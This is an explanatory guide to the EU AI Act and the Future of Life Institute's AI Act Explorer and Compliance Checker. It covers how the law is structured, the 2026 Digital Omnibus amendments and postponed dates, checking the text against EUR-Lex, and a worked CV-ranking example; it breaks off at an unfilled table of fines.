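# The AI Act Explorer as a starting point for work on the EU AI Act

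## What the site offers, who runs it and how the law is laid out

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that other companies build products on. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu presents the law article by article, along with tools and guides. The Future of Life Institute, which runs the site, is a non-profit and not an EU body, although its web address may look official.

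On 27 July 2026, the home page of the Future of Life Institute's site, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, led with two tools. The AI Act Explorer ("the Explorer" from here on) is an online edition of the law that readers can browse or search. The Compliance Checker is a questionnaire that takes about ten minutes and tells users which duties they may have under the Act, though the institute warns that it "is a simplification". The page also offered a ten-minute summary of the law, a guide for small businesses, and a timeline of official tasks that covered only 2024 and 2025.

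On 25 July 2026, the site menu on *The AI Act*, a page by Risto Uuk (2021), also listed an implementation timeline, an archive of earlier drafts, and pages on technical standards, whistleblowing and each member state's plans. Several more pages covered the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. There were guides for businesses, including ones on staffing software and the transparency rules in Article 50, and a link to a biweekly newsletter. Some of the site's wording is out of date. The "About us" page still contained the word "proposed" in reference to the law on 31 May 2026, nearly two years after the EU adopted the Act.

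On the *About us* page, the Future of Life Institute describes itself as an independent non-profit that works to reduce large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies. It makes grants, runs educational outreach and takes part in policy-making. Its priorities in Europe are AI and autonomous weapons. It also had its own position on what the AI Act should say.

### How the Act is built

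The home page sorts AI uses into three groups: banned, high-risk, and everything else, which it describes as largely unregulated. This is a little too simple, because some systems that are not high-risk, such as chatbots, are still subject to transparency requirements. The European Commission counts these as a fourth group in an FAQ of 28 April 2026. The rules for general-purpose models are separate from these groups.

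The 2024 text of the Act has 180 recitals, followed by 113 articles in 13 chapters, then 13 annexes. In July 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, whose changes included postponing the high-risk duties. *Explore the EU AI Act*, a page on a different independent site, lists 119 articles and 14 annexes for the amended law. The same page also advertises 306 "legal records", an old count that matches the total number of recitals, articles and annexes in the 2024 text. New articles have letters in their numbers, such as 4a and 60a, so the existing articles keep their numbers.

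The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), the common manual for EU drafters, puts subject matter and scope first, followed by definitions, rights and obligations, delegated powers and procedure, and final provisions. The AI Act broadly follows this order. Article 2 covers scope, Article 3 contains the definitions, Article 5 sets out the bans, Chapter III contains the high-risk rules, and Article 113 gives the dates. Chapters can contain sections, but article numbers run continuously through the whole law, so a citation needs only the article number.

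Articles are divided into numbered paragraphs, then unnumbered subparagraphs, then lettered points. "Article 5(1), first subparagraph, point (ba)" therefore means a point that the Omnibus inserted after point (b) in the first block of text in paragraph 1 of Article 5. *The AI Act Explorer*, the Future of Life Institute's page for the tool, still incorrectly stated on 27 August 2026 that the Act consists of 12 "titles", which in EU drafting are a level above chapters. The adopted Act has no titles, and the sentence is apparently left over from the drafts.

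Hardly any rule in the Act is complete in one place. Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, which is the home page's own example of a high-risk use:

- Article 3(1) defines an "AI system", and the software has to meet that definition before anything else matters.
- Article 6(2) refers to Annex III, which lists eight sensitive areas, employment among them, with specific uses under each. Software on that list is high-risk unless an exception in Article 6 applies.
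- Chapter III then has one section on what a high-risk system must be like and another on what each party must do.
- Article 11(1), one of those requirements, calls for technical documentation, and Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain.
- Article 113 fixes the date from which the company has to comply.

The annexes help determine what the law requires. In the example, whether the company has any high-risk duties depends on a list in one of them.

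Recitals, the numbered paragraphs before Article 1, set out the legislators' reasons. EUPATI's *Recital (EU)*, a glossary entry from a training programme for patients, gives the usual view that recitals do not bind as articles do but can matter a good deal where an article is ambiguous. The Commission uses them this way in its FAQ. Article 3 defines AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately, and the Commission cites Recital 97 to explain that a model becomes a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

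Recital numbers don't correspond to article numbers. Recital 12, for example, helps to interpret Article 3(1), not Article 12. An amending law also has its own recitals, which are not added to the 180 in the AI Act. The legislators' reasons for postponing the high-risk duties are in Recital 40 of the Omnibus, but the AI Act has an unrelated Recital 40, so a memo from late 2026 that cites only "Recital 40" could be referring to either.

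### Which text is the law, and from when

EU laws become binding through publication in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, which appears on EUR-Lex, the EU's official website for its law. According to EUR-Lex's *Publication of the Official Journal*, the Court of Justice held in 2007 that the EU cannot enforce a law against individuals unless it has properly published that law in the Journal, and that putting the text online did not count as proper publication under the rules of the time. A later regulation made the electronic edition on EUR-Lex the authentic one from July 2013. That edition carries an electronic signature or seal that anyone can check. The Explorer's copy of the AI Act, like every other copy, is a reproduction.

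The AI Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Act Texts* correctly stated on 25 August 2026. Elsewhere the site refers to the "Official Journal version of 13 June 2024". This is the same text, referred to by the date of the regulation instead of the date of publication.

The authentic text of the AI Act is harder to read once it has been amended. The Omnibus is a list of edits to the Act, for example that paragraph 5 of Article 10 "is deleted". After July 2026 the binding law is therefore spread over two documents, and a reader has to apply the edits to see the result. The EU's Publications Office does this in consolidated texts, which merge a law with its later amendments and corrections. According to EUR-Lex, tags in these texts mark which act each passage comes from, and the date in the header is when the latest included amendment becomes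 applicable. EUR-Lex also states that consolidated texts "have no legal effect", so if one differs from the Journal, the Journal version applies.

Private versions exist as well. In *AI Act as amended by Omnibus (Recast, original and redline)*, Michael says he made his own because amended EU law is really hard to read and official consolidated versions come late. Such a version can be very handy for seeing what changed, but it has even less legal standing than an official consolidated text.

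A law enters into force when it becomes part of the legal order, but people must follow it only from the date it applies, which can be years later. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first bans applied from 2 February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, while its general date of application was 2 August 2026. To postpone the high-risk duties in time, the Omnibus had to enter into force before that general date. The law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that the EU published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026 and that it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the general date of application.

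Even the Commission mixes up "enter into force" and "apply". In its FAQ of April 2026, it wrote that the duties for AI in regulated products "enter into force" on 2 August 2027. They had been in force since 2024, and the Commission meant that they would start to apply on that date. The Omnibus has since moved that date too. When a source gives a date for the AI Act, it helps to check which of the two it refers to.

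### How the Explorer changed with the law

The Explorer was online while the AI Act was still a draft. Its changelog, as it stood on 27 August 2026, begins in February 2024, when the online text was incomplete. On 15 February the institute corrected an error in a recital after Aleksandr Tiulkanov explained the mistake. On 26 February it added eleven missing articles and nine missing recitals. The added articles included Article 3, which contains the definitions and without which much of the Act is hard to interpret.

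On 11 April 2024 the institute renamed and reordered everything to match the text that the European Parliament had adopted on 13 March. It updated the cross-references and links on 16 April. Commentary from before April 2024 can therefore cite provisions, such as Article 68a, that are not in the adopted law. On 2 May the institute replaced the whole text with Parliament's corrected version of 19 April. It replaced that version with the Official Journal text on 24 July, twelve days after publication.

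The changelog ends there. A month after the Omnibus entered into force, this edition ("the old Explorer") still labelled its text as the 2024 version. Its banner directed readers to a rebuilt beta edition ("the new Explorer"), which the institute advertised as offering all 24 official languages, side-by-side comparison of languages and links to single paragraphs, with a chatbot to come later. On 29 August 2026, the new Explorer also held other documents, including the text of the Omnibus, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for companies that make general-purpose models.

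Both editions put AI-generated text close to official text. The article summaries in the old Explorer are AI-generated, and the Future of Life Institute credits them to a group called Digital Policy Alert. In the new edition, the institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* offers AI-generated translations of a code that officially exists only in English. The institute labels both, but someone who arrives from a search engine and copies a paragraph may not notice the label.

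The institute reports more than 150,000 users a month, but it doesn't explain how it counted them or separate policy researchers from compliance staff or students. *Useful Resources from the Future of Life Institute (FLI)* (2024), a blog post from May of that year, recommended the Explorer when it still showed the April draft. *Awesome EU AI Act*, a community list of links, calls the site the most comprehensive independent resource. *EU AI Act*, a page of notes on digital ethics, finds it detailed and useful but adds a caution about the institute's funding. None of the three is a course syllabus or a career guide, so they are weak evidence of what people who train policy researchers recommend.

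### Two Explorers and two Compliance Checkers

The site is not official, though some readers think it is. The institute states on the Explorer page that its resource "is not associated with the European Union", but Longterm Wiki's *EU AI Act* wrongly lists it as the "Official Resource Hub" for the law. A .eu address does not show whether a site is official.

The confusion became easier to make in autumn 2025. On 8 October the Commission opened the AI Act Service Desk, a team that answers questions about the law, and an information site, as it announced in *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025). Besides a question form, the site has two main tools, which the Commission named the AI Act Explorer and the Compliance Checker. Article 62(3)(b) of the Act requires the Commission to build a platform of this kind, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in *Get your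 AI Act together*, but the article does not require those names. The institute told its readers about the new tools in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #88*.

The address is the quickest way to tell the sites apart. The Commission's pages are under ec.europa.eu, while the institute's are under artificialintelligenceact.eu and name the Future of Life Institute in the footer. The form for sending questions to the Service Desk is on the Commission's site. A beta label doesn't distinguish them, because the Commission's checker page, *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*, also had one on 16 April 2026.

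The law firm ZwillGen tested the Commission's two tools in *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025). It liked the official Explorer's short summaries and its list of relevant recitals under each article, but found that some unaffiliated explorers, which it did not name, also linked recitals to individual paragraphs and turned every mention of an annex into a link. It is therefore reasonable to read the Act in an unofficial edition. However, neither Explorer is the Official Journal, so even the Commission's copy is not the authentic text.

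A paper from before October 2025 that cites "the AI Act Explorer" cannot be referring to the Commission's. After that month the name alone is ambiguous, so a careful citation also gives the publisher and the date of access.

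## Looking up a provision and checking it against the official text

Suppose a company sells software for ranking CVs and wants to know when it must start meeting the high-risk rules. For a new product, the date is 2 December 2027. Someone who looked this up in the old Explorer on 27 August 2026 would have arrived at 2 August 2026, and might have told the company it was already 25 days late. The right article is easy to find in either edition, but it is harder to tell which version of the law is on the screen.

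### Find the article and what it depends on

The Act's dates are in Article 113, not in the articles that contain the duties, so a beginner can read the right duty and never see when it applies. The new Explorer helps. In a copy of 7 October 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 6*, the page that covers which systems are high-risk, has date labels on individual paragraphs, each citing the relevant part of Article 113. Paragraph 2, which covers the uses listed in Annex III, is labelled 2 December 2027. Paragraph 5, which requires the Commission to publish guidelines, is labelled 2 August 2026 because Article 113 exempts it from the postponement. Someone reading Article 113 alone could easily overlook that exemption.

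The new Explorer puts definitions in pop-up boxes on the words of the article, so a reader can check what "provider" means without leaving Article 6. The boxes reproduce Article 3 for the Act's own terms, but may only summarise definitions from other laws. The box for "profiling", for example, shortens the definition in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

The recitals that explain the Omnibus's changes are in the Omnibus itself, so looking up recitals takes more care since the amendment. Recital 7 of the Omnibus, for instance, explains that the old definition of "safety component" could make too many systems high-risk. For the 2024 text, the old Explorer drew on Kai Zenner's table matching recitals to articles.

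The new Explorer can open an annex in a side panel, which the Future of Life Institute calls a "side peek", so a reader can keep Annex III open next to Article 6. Comparing languages side by side is useful for more than translation, because every official language version of an EU law is equally authentic, and a phrase that is ambiguous in English may be clear in French or German. Readers can also use the links to single paragraphs to send a colleague to the exact passage.

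### Establish which version is on the screen

A reader can tell the amended text from the 2024 text by checking Article 6 or Article 113. Only the amended text has paragraphs 1a, 1b and 1c in Article 6 and a point (d) in the list of dates in Article 113.

These checks are safer than relying on a site's description of its own text. On 25 August 2026, the Future of Life Institute's page of Act texts still called the 2024 version "the final version of the text to be enforced", a month after the amendment. It also recommended the "Final draft" of January 2024 as the most up-to-date version. Law firms' pages can be out of date too. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, part of the firm's guide to EU and UK AI law, reproduces the 2024 wording.

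*Article 6* in the European Commission's own Explorer also had the 2024 text on 30 May 2026. That was correct then, because the Omnibus was still two months from entering into force. The copy from that date can't show whether the Commission has since updated the page, so a reader should look for paragraph 1a there too.

### Work out the date

Article 113 of the 2024 text does not mention Annex III. It sets a general application date of 2 August 2026 and lists exceptions. The only exception for high-risk systems postpones Article 6(1), which covers AI in products such as toys and lifts, to 2 August 2027. The CV-ranking tool is high-risk under Article 6(2) and Annex III, so the general date applied to it.

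Point 40 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Omnibus as published in the Official Journal, replaces point (c) of Article 113. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and most of the duties, now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems in the products that Annex I covers. The CV tool's provider therefore has 16 more months to comply.

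| Rule | Date in the 2024 text | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as ranking CVs | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content under Article 50(2), for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |

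The date for the rules on general-purpose models remained 2 August 2025. Article 111(3), reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives providers whose models were already on the market by then until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Article 111(2) also matters for the CV tool. If a high-risk system is on the market before the date the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company that launches its tool in mid-2027 and then leaves the design alone may therefore never have to meet the high-risk rules for it. If the tool is intended for public authorities, however, its provider and deployer must both comply by 2 August 2030. The Act's bans apply whether or not a system is exempt from the high-risk rules.

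Article 111(2) refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", but the chapter has several. Section 4 has applied since 2025. Sections 1 to 3 apply from one of two dates, depending on the system. Section 5, on conformity assessment and registration, was not included in the postponement, so it falls under the general date of August 2026. The natural reading for an Annex III system is 2 December 2027, because the rule that makes it high-risk does not apply before then. Still, a company that plans to rely on the exception should ask a lawyer.

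### What else the Omnibus changed

An old copy of the Act can have outdated requirements as well as outdated dates. Holistic AI, an AI governance company that runs a rival online edition, counts 36 amended articles and six new ones. Some of the changes affect what companies must do now.

Article 4, for example, used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support it, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The legislators deleted it and moved its content to a new Article 4a, which extends the permission, under the same safeguards, to deployers and to other AI systems and models. A 2025 memo that cites Article 10(5) therefore refers to a paragraph that no longer exists.

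According to the Omnibus text in the Future of Life Institute's new Explorer, the two new bans in Article 5 make selling an image generator illegal in only two cases. Either the system is intended to make the prohibited material, or that output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

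The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so makers of AI safety components for machines will find most of their AI requirements in the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add rules to that law that apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole charge, with some exceptions, of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. Article 75 in the amended text is worth checking before advising on who enforces a rule.

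### Two mistakes in what the new Explorer adds

The new Explorer has the correct text for the dates. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, in a copy of 2 October 2026, matches the wording of the Omnibus in the Official Journal. The mistakes are in the material the institute has added around the law.

On 7 October, the date labels on Article 6 still read "Comes into force 2 December 2027", but the wording in Article 113 is "shall apply from" that date. Article 6 has been in force since 1 August 2024, and its three new paragraphs since 27 July 2026. The page for Article 113 correctly uses "Comes into force" for 1 August 2024. The error on Article 6 does no harm in a compliance calendar, but someone who copies the label into a legal memo will be stating that Article 6 is not yet law.

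The other mistake is a pop-up that gives the wrong meaning of "subject". Under Article 6(4), a provider who considers that an Annex III system is not high-risk "shall be subject to" a duty to register it. The new Explorer defines "subject" here as a person who takes part in a test of an AI system in real-world conditions, which is the definition in Article 3(58). It does the same inside its box for "personal data", where "data subject" means a person the data are about.

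This will mislead few readers, but it suggests that software places the boxes by matching words. The missing boxes fit that explanation. In the copy of 7 October, "AI system" has a box but "AI systems" does not, and "national competent authorities" in paragraph 4 has none either, although Article 3(48) defines the singular. A term without a box may therefore still be defined in the Act, so anyone whose argument depends on a definition should read Article 3 itself.

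### Compare the text with EUR-Lex

The consolidated text is the easiest official version to check against. According to EUR-Lex's *Finding consolidated texts*, readers can reach it from the original Act's page by clicking "This act has been changed", next to the "in force" indicator. A panel on the left lists every consolidated version, with the one applicable today in bold at the top.

EUR-Lex's *Exploring a consolidated text* explains the margin tags that show where each piece of text comes from: B for the original law, M with a number for an amending law, and C for a correction. Arrows next to each M tag lead to the next change from the same law, so a reader can go through all the Omnibus's edits one by one. The new Explorer's copy of Article 6, by contrast, does not mark paragraphs 1a to 1c as new.

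Each version also has a CELEX number, EUR-Lex's identifier for documents. The amended Act's is 02024R1689-20260727. According to EUR-Lex's *Frequently asked questions* (2018), the initial 0 stands for a consolidated text, R for a regulation, and the last eight digits for a date. The original Act's number begins with 3 instead. If an amending law sets no date of application, EUR-Lex uses the date the law enters into force, according to its *Consolidation methodology*. The Omnibus sets no date of application for itself as a whole, so the amended Act's number uses the date the Omnibus enters into force, 27 July 2026.

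The date of a consolidated text can mislead readers about which rules already apply. EUR-Lex describes a consolidated text as the rules applicable at a certain point in time, but the version of 27 July 2026 includes high-risk rules that nobody has to follow until December 2027. Readers still need Article 113 to see when each rule starts to apply.

EUR-Lex's *Consolidation* states that the process strictly follows the instructions in the amending law and changes nothing in the content. Errors in a consolidated text are therefore unlikely, but only the Official Journal is authentic. The Publications Office of the European Union confirms this in the *Legal notice* for CheckLex, its tool for verifying the Journal's electronic signatures. EUR-Lex notes that each law has had its own authentic PDF since October 2023, so that PDF is the file to save when a lot depends on the wording.

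The last check for the CV tool is to open the Omnibus in the Official Journal and confirm that, in point 40 of its Article 1, the new point (c)(i) gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III. This takes a minute, and EUR-Lex is a better place to do it than the new Explorer's copy of the Omnibus. On 29 August 2026 the institute described that copy as the official text "exactly as published", but the copy put Article 1 under a "Chapter I", and the Omnibus has no chapters.

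A law firm's marked-up comparison is useful for finding out what changed and why. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), last updated three days after the Omnibus entered into force, shows additions in green and deletions in red. Footnotes point to the Omnibus recitals that explain a change. It is a poor source to copy from, because old and new words run together once the colours are lost. Article 2(2), for example, comes out as "shall appliesy only".

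### Machine-written summaries and translations

The old Explorer's AI-generated summaries are a reasonable way to find the right article, but relying on them for what the article requires is risky because so much of the Act consists of exceptions. Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task. Under the same paragraph, however, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A summary that omits this profiling rule gives the wrong answer for any tool that profiles job applicants, and the reader can't tell from the summary that anything is missing.

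Holistic AI refuses to publish such summaries for a similar reason. Its *The EU AI Act, made easier to navigate* calls a machine-written paraphrase of a binding rule "a liability rather than a feature". The company keeps interpretation in signed and dated guides, and each provision has a link to EUR-Lex and the date of the last check. Holistic AI sells compliance services, so it has an interest in looking careful, and it gives no figures on how often such summaries are wrong. The argument is still good for a law built like this, and an amendment makes it stronger because someone has to notice that an old summary no longer matches the text.

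Some translations are easier to check than others. On 1 July 2026, the Future of Life Institute noted on a page of the old Explorer that its translation of the Act was machine-generated and not official. A German or Polish reader could check that translation against the official version in their language on EUR-Lex. The new Explorer's AI translations of the Code of Practice have no official counterpart in the same language. The Future of Life Institute refers readers to the AI Office's English PDFs for the authoritative version, and anyone quoting the Code in another language should check the quotation against them. The Code is worth reading alongside Articles 53 and 55 because it is meant to help companies meet the duties in those articles, but by its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

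### Which source to use and which to cite

| Source | Legal standing | How current | Ease of use | Use in a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new Explorer | None; a private copy | Article 6 had the amended text on 7 October 2026 | The easiest to read, with definitions, dates and languages on one page | Only for points about the site itself |
| The Commission's Explorer | Not authentic, despite its official publisher | Article 6 had the 2024 text on 30 May 2026, before the amendment | Good for short summaries and relevant recitals | For the Commission's explanations, not for the law |
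| EUR-Lex consolidated text | No legal effect | Includes the Omnibus, in the version of 27 July 2026 | One official document, with every change tagged | As an aid to the reader, next to the Journal reference |
| Official Journal | Authentic | Complete, but spread over the Act and the Omnibus | The hardest, because the reader has to apply the edits | Yes |

For most questions it makes sense to read in the new Explorer, check the consolidated text, and open the Journal only for the passage that matters. A brief for a client or a regulator should cite the Journal even if its author did all the reading elsewhere.

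The new Explorer's labels shorten the reference for the CV tool to "Article 113(c)(i)". Because the paragraphs of Article 113 have no numbers, the full form is "Article 113, third paragraph, point (c)(i), of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (OJ L, 2024/1689, 12.7.2024), as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (OJ L, 2026/1744, 24.7.2026)". EUR-Lex lists both Journal references, along with a permanent link for each law, the European Legislation Identifier (ELI). A link ending in "oj" leads to the law as the Journal published it, while the same link without "oj" leads to the latest consolidated version, which will change the next time the EU amends the Act.

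## Working out who has which duties with the Compliance Checker

The company that sells the CV-ranking tool and the employer that uses it have different duties under the AI Act. The Compliance Checker is meant to show which duties apply to each. The Future of Life Institute's *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* (2025) is a PDF flowchart version that sets out every question and possible result. It is more useful for research than the web form because readers can see how a different answer would change the result.

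### The questions in order

The flowchart starts with the definition of an AI system and leaves users to judge whether their software meets it. Recital 12 of the Act helps them decide, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. For example, a tool that sorts CVs by years of experience may not be an AI system.

Users then choose a role. A company with two roles has to complete the questionnaire twice.

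| Role | Who has it | Main duties if the system is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name | Article 16 |
| Deployer | Uses the system under its authority, other than for personal purposes | Article 26, sometimes also Article 27 |
| Importer | Is located in the EU and markets a system that bears the name of someone outside it | Article 23 |
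| Distributor | Supplies the system in the EU without being its provider or importer | Article 24 |
| Product manufacturer | Markets the system together with its own product, under its own name | Article 16, because it counts as the provider |
| Authorised representative | Is located in the EU and acts for a provider under a written mandate | Article 22 |

The next question is about changes to the system, because a change can turn another company into the provider. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An employer that starts ranking CVs with a general chatbot may therefore take on a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider then has to help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that the chatbot must not be turned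 into a high-risk system.

The high-risk questions begin with products that other EU laws regulate, such as cars, toys and medical devices. Users then tick any of the eight areas in Annex III that apply. The law covers only particular uses within each area. For recruitment, the law firm Pinsent Masons mentions targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Software that books interview rooms is in the employment area but does none of these things, so its seller should tick "None of the above". Users who tick an area must say whether the system poses a significant risk of harm. If they answer yes, the system counts as high-risk.

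The next step is to check whether the Act applies. It covers providers that place systems on the EU market and deployers located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU.

Companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market have duties under Article 53. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the flowchart links to training with more than 10^25 operations. The exclusion for purely military use ends the questionnaire, while those for research, open-source release and personal use only add a note to the results. Users then check their system against eight prohibited practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. A question on transparency covers chatbots, deepfakes and other generated content.

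The last question, for deployers of high-risk systems, is whether they are a public body or provide public services. If so, they must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how the system could affect people's rights, before they use it. This question is too narrow, because Article 27 also requires the assessment from anyone who uses high-risk AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private bank could therefore answer no and miss this duty.

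### The CV tool, from both sides

Suppose a Canadian company sells the tool to EU employers under its own name. It chooses "Provider", reports no changes, ticks employment and answers yes on significant risk because the software profiles applicants. Under scope, it ticks the box for placing AI systems on the EU market. No general-purpose model, exclusion, ban or transparency duty applies. The company receives an AI literacy duty under Article 4 and a provider's duties under Article 16, which are to:

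- meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, on matters such as risk management, data quality, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy
- run a quality management system and keep documentation and logs
- assess the system's conformity, sign an EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking
- register in the EU database
- correct a system that does not comply, and show authorities on request that it does.

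The company does the conformity assessment for employment tools itself. If the software also writes summaries of candidates, the company would also tick "generating synthetic text" and would have to mark the summaries as AI-generated under Article 50(2).

The flowchart's result leaves out this company's duty, as a provider outside the EU, to appoint an authorised representative inside it (Article 22). The flowchart has no question on where a provider is located, and its result for providers mentions only Article 16. It also omits monitoring after sale (Article 72) and reporting serious incidents (Article 73). The web form may be more complete, since its changelog records a full description of provider duties from 3 July 2025.

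Now suppose a German retailer buys the tool. It chooses "Deployer", makes no changes, gives the same high-risk answers and ticks the box for being located in the EU. As a private company with no public service role, it answers no to the last question. It receives the AI literacy duty and a deployer's duties under Article 26. It must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- give oversight to people with the right training and authority
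- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system and report serious incidents
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

A city council using the same tool would also have to do the impact assessment and register its use. Any employer should also be ready for questions from rejected applicants. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes that Article 86 lets people obtain explanations of individual decisions based on Annex III systems, which the flowchart does not mention.

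Under Article 25, the retailer remains a deployer unless it makes one of the changes described above. The flowchart could worry the retailer, because some of the high-risk results for users who are not providers include the label "Become a Provider". Read literally, this would make every employer that uses a high-risk tool the provider of that tool. That can't be the intention, because a later question is for deployers of high-risk systems.

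For this case, the Future of Life Institute's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* (2026) is useful to read alongside the results. It covers tools that screen, rank or match candidates, but it dates from March 2026, before the Omnibus.

### Why the answer on significant risk decides the result

Suppose the Canadian company reasons that the ranking is only preparation because a recruiter always makes the final choice. Preparing for an assessment is one of the four conditions for the exception in Article 6(3), so the company answers no to the question about significant risk. The result then no longer lists its duties under Article 16. It only has to document its reasoning, register the system and show the documentation to authorities on request. If the retailer also answers no, its only remaining duty is AI literacy.

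"No" is the wrong answer for this tool, because the exception never covers systems that profile people. In the new Explorer, the Future of Life Institute summarises the GDPR's definition of profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, including work performance. Scoring CVs to predict who would do a job well fits that definition closely. A tool that only checks whether each application includes a required certificate is much more likely to qualify for the exception.

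The flowchart includes the profiling rule in a note under the question, but the note helps only users who recognise their product in it. A company that calls its feature "matching" may not realise that the rule applies. The checker also relies on users to decide whether their company is a provider, whether an update is a "substantial modification" and whether their software is an AI system at all. These are legal questions, and a list of duties based on a wrong answer will look just as definite as one based on correct answers.

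Companies were already finding classification hard while the Act was a draft. In the Checker's FAQ, the Future of Life Institute cites a study of 106 AI systems in businesses by appliedAI, a German AI initiative. The study classed 18% as high-risk, 42% as low-risk and 40% as unclear. Employment was one of the main areas of doubt. In a related survey of 113 EU startups, 33% expected their systems to be high-risk, while the Commission had estimated that 5–15% of applications would face stricter rules. Both predate the final law, and the survey measured expectations, so neither shows how many systems are high-risk today.

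### Where the Commission's guidelines stand

Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the draft gives examples for each high-risk purpose in Annex III of systems that are high-risk, systems that are not, and systems that qualify for the Article 6(3) exception.

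One of the high-risk examples is very close to the CV tool. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* summarises it as a tool that scores, ranks or shortlists candidates, where the scores are the primary input for the decision. It would be risky for a seller to conclude that a tool with less influence is exempt. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reads the draft as covering tools that materially influence a hiring decision, even if a person makes it. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines*, human involvement has no effect on classification. Annex III itself covers systems for evaluating candidates and sets no condition on how much the score counts.

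The law firm Gowling WLG also concludes from the draft that a disclaimer does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if customers are realistically going to use it for a high-risk purpose, and that splitting the system into modules does not either. On this reading, the company could not avoid the high-risk rules by describing its CV tool's ranking as "for information only" and selling it to recruiters anyway.

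Neither the draft nor the final version will be binding, so a court could read Article 6 differently. The Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July 2026. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* both give the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. Anyone citing the guidelines should first check the Commission's page for the final version. The Omnibus left Article 6(3) and Annex III unchanged, so the draft's employment examples still fit the law. The draft's material on safety components needs more care, because the Omnibus later changed the definition.

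### What a questionnaire from 2025 gets wrong

In a copy of 26 August 2026, the Checker's page still named the 2024 text as its basis. The last change in its log was from 3 July 2025, and the flowchart dates from 28 July 2025. Both are about a year older than the Omnibus. The flowchart is therefore wrong or incomplete on several points:

- **AI literacy:** The result still has the stricter duty from 2024, to "ensure a sufficient level" of it among staff.
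- **Prohibited practices:** The list lacks the two new bans in Article 5.
- **Machinery:** It is still in the same list as toys and lifts, although the Omnibus moved it to Section B of Annex I.
- **Safety components:** The definition is the one from 2024.
- **Handover:** The result mentions information, materials and access, but not the new requirement to tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes. Authorities can now fine companies that fail to cooperate.

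The results contain no dates, so the postponement of the high-risk rules has not made them wrong. But the Canadian company also does not learn from them that most of its duties start in December 2027.

Some errors are older than the Omnibus. The flowchart refers product manufacturers to "Recital 47 and Recital 166 obligations", although the binding rule is in Article 25(3). It also cites the exception in Article 6(3) as "Article 6 point 2a", a number from a draft.

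A more serious error affects makers of toys, lifts and medical devices. One condition in the flowchart ends the questionnaire with a "High-risk Exception" for anyone who ticked a product in question HR2 or HR6, meaning that almost none of the Act applies. Under Article 2(2), that exception is for products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft, which are listed in question HR1. The question numbers have probably shifted, since a hint under HR3 also refers to the wrong question. Someone who follows the PDF as printed could conclude that a high-risk medical device is almost entirely exempt.

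The fines listed in the FAQ on the Checker's page are wrong. They come from the European Parliament's negotiating position, and the final figures in Article 99 are different. Each maximum fine is a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Infringement | FAQ on 26 August 2026 | Article 99 |
|---|---|---|
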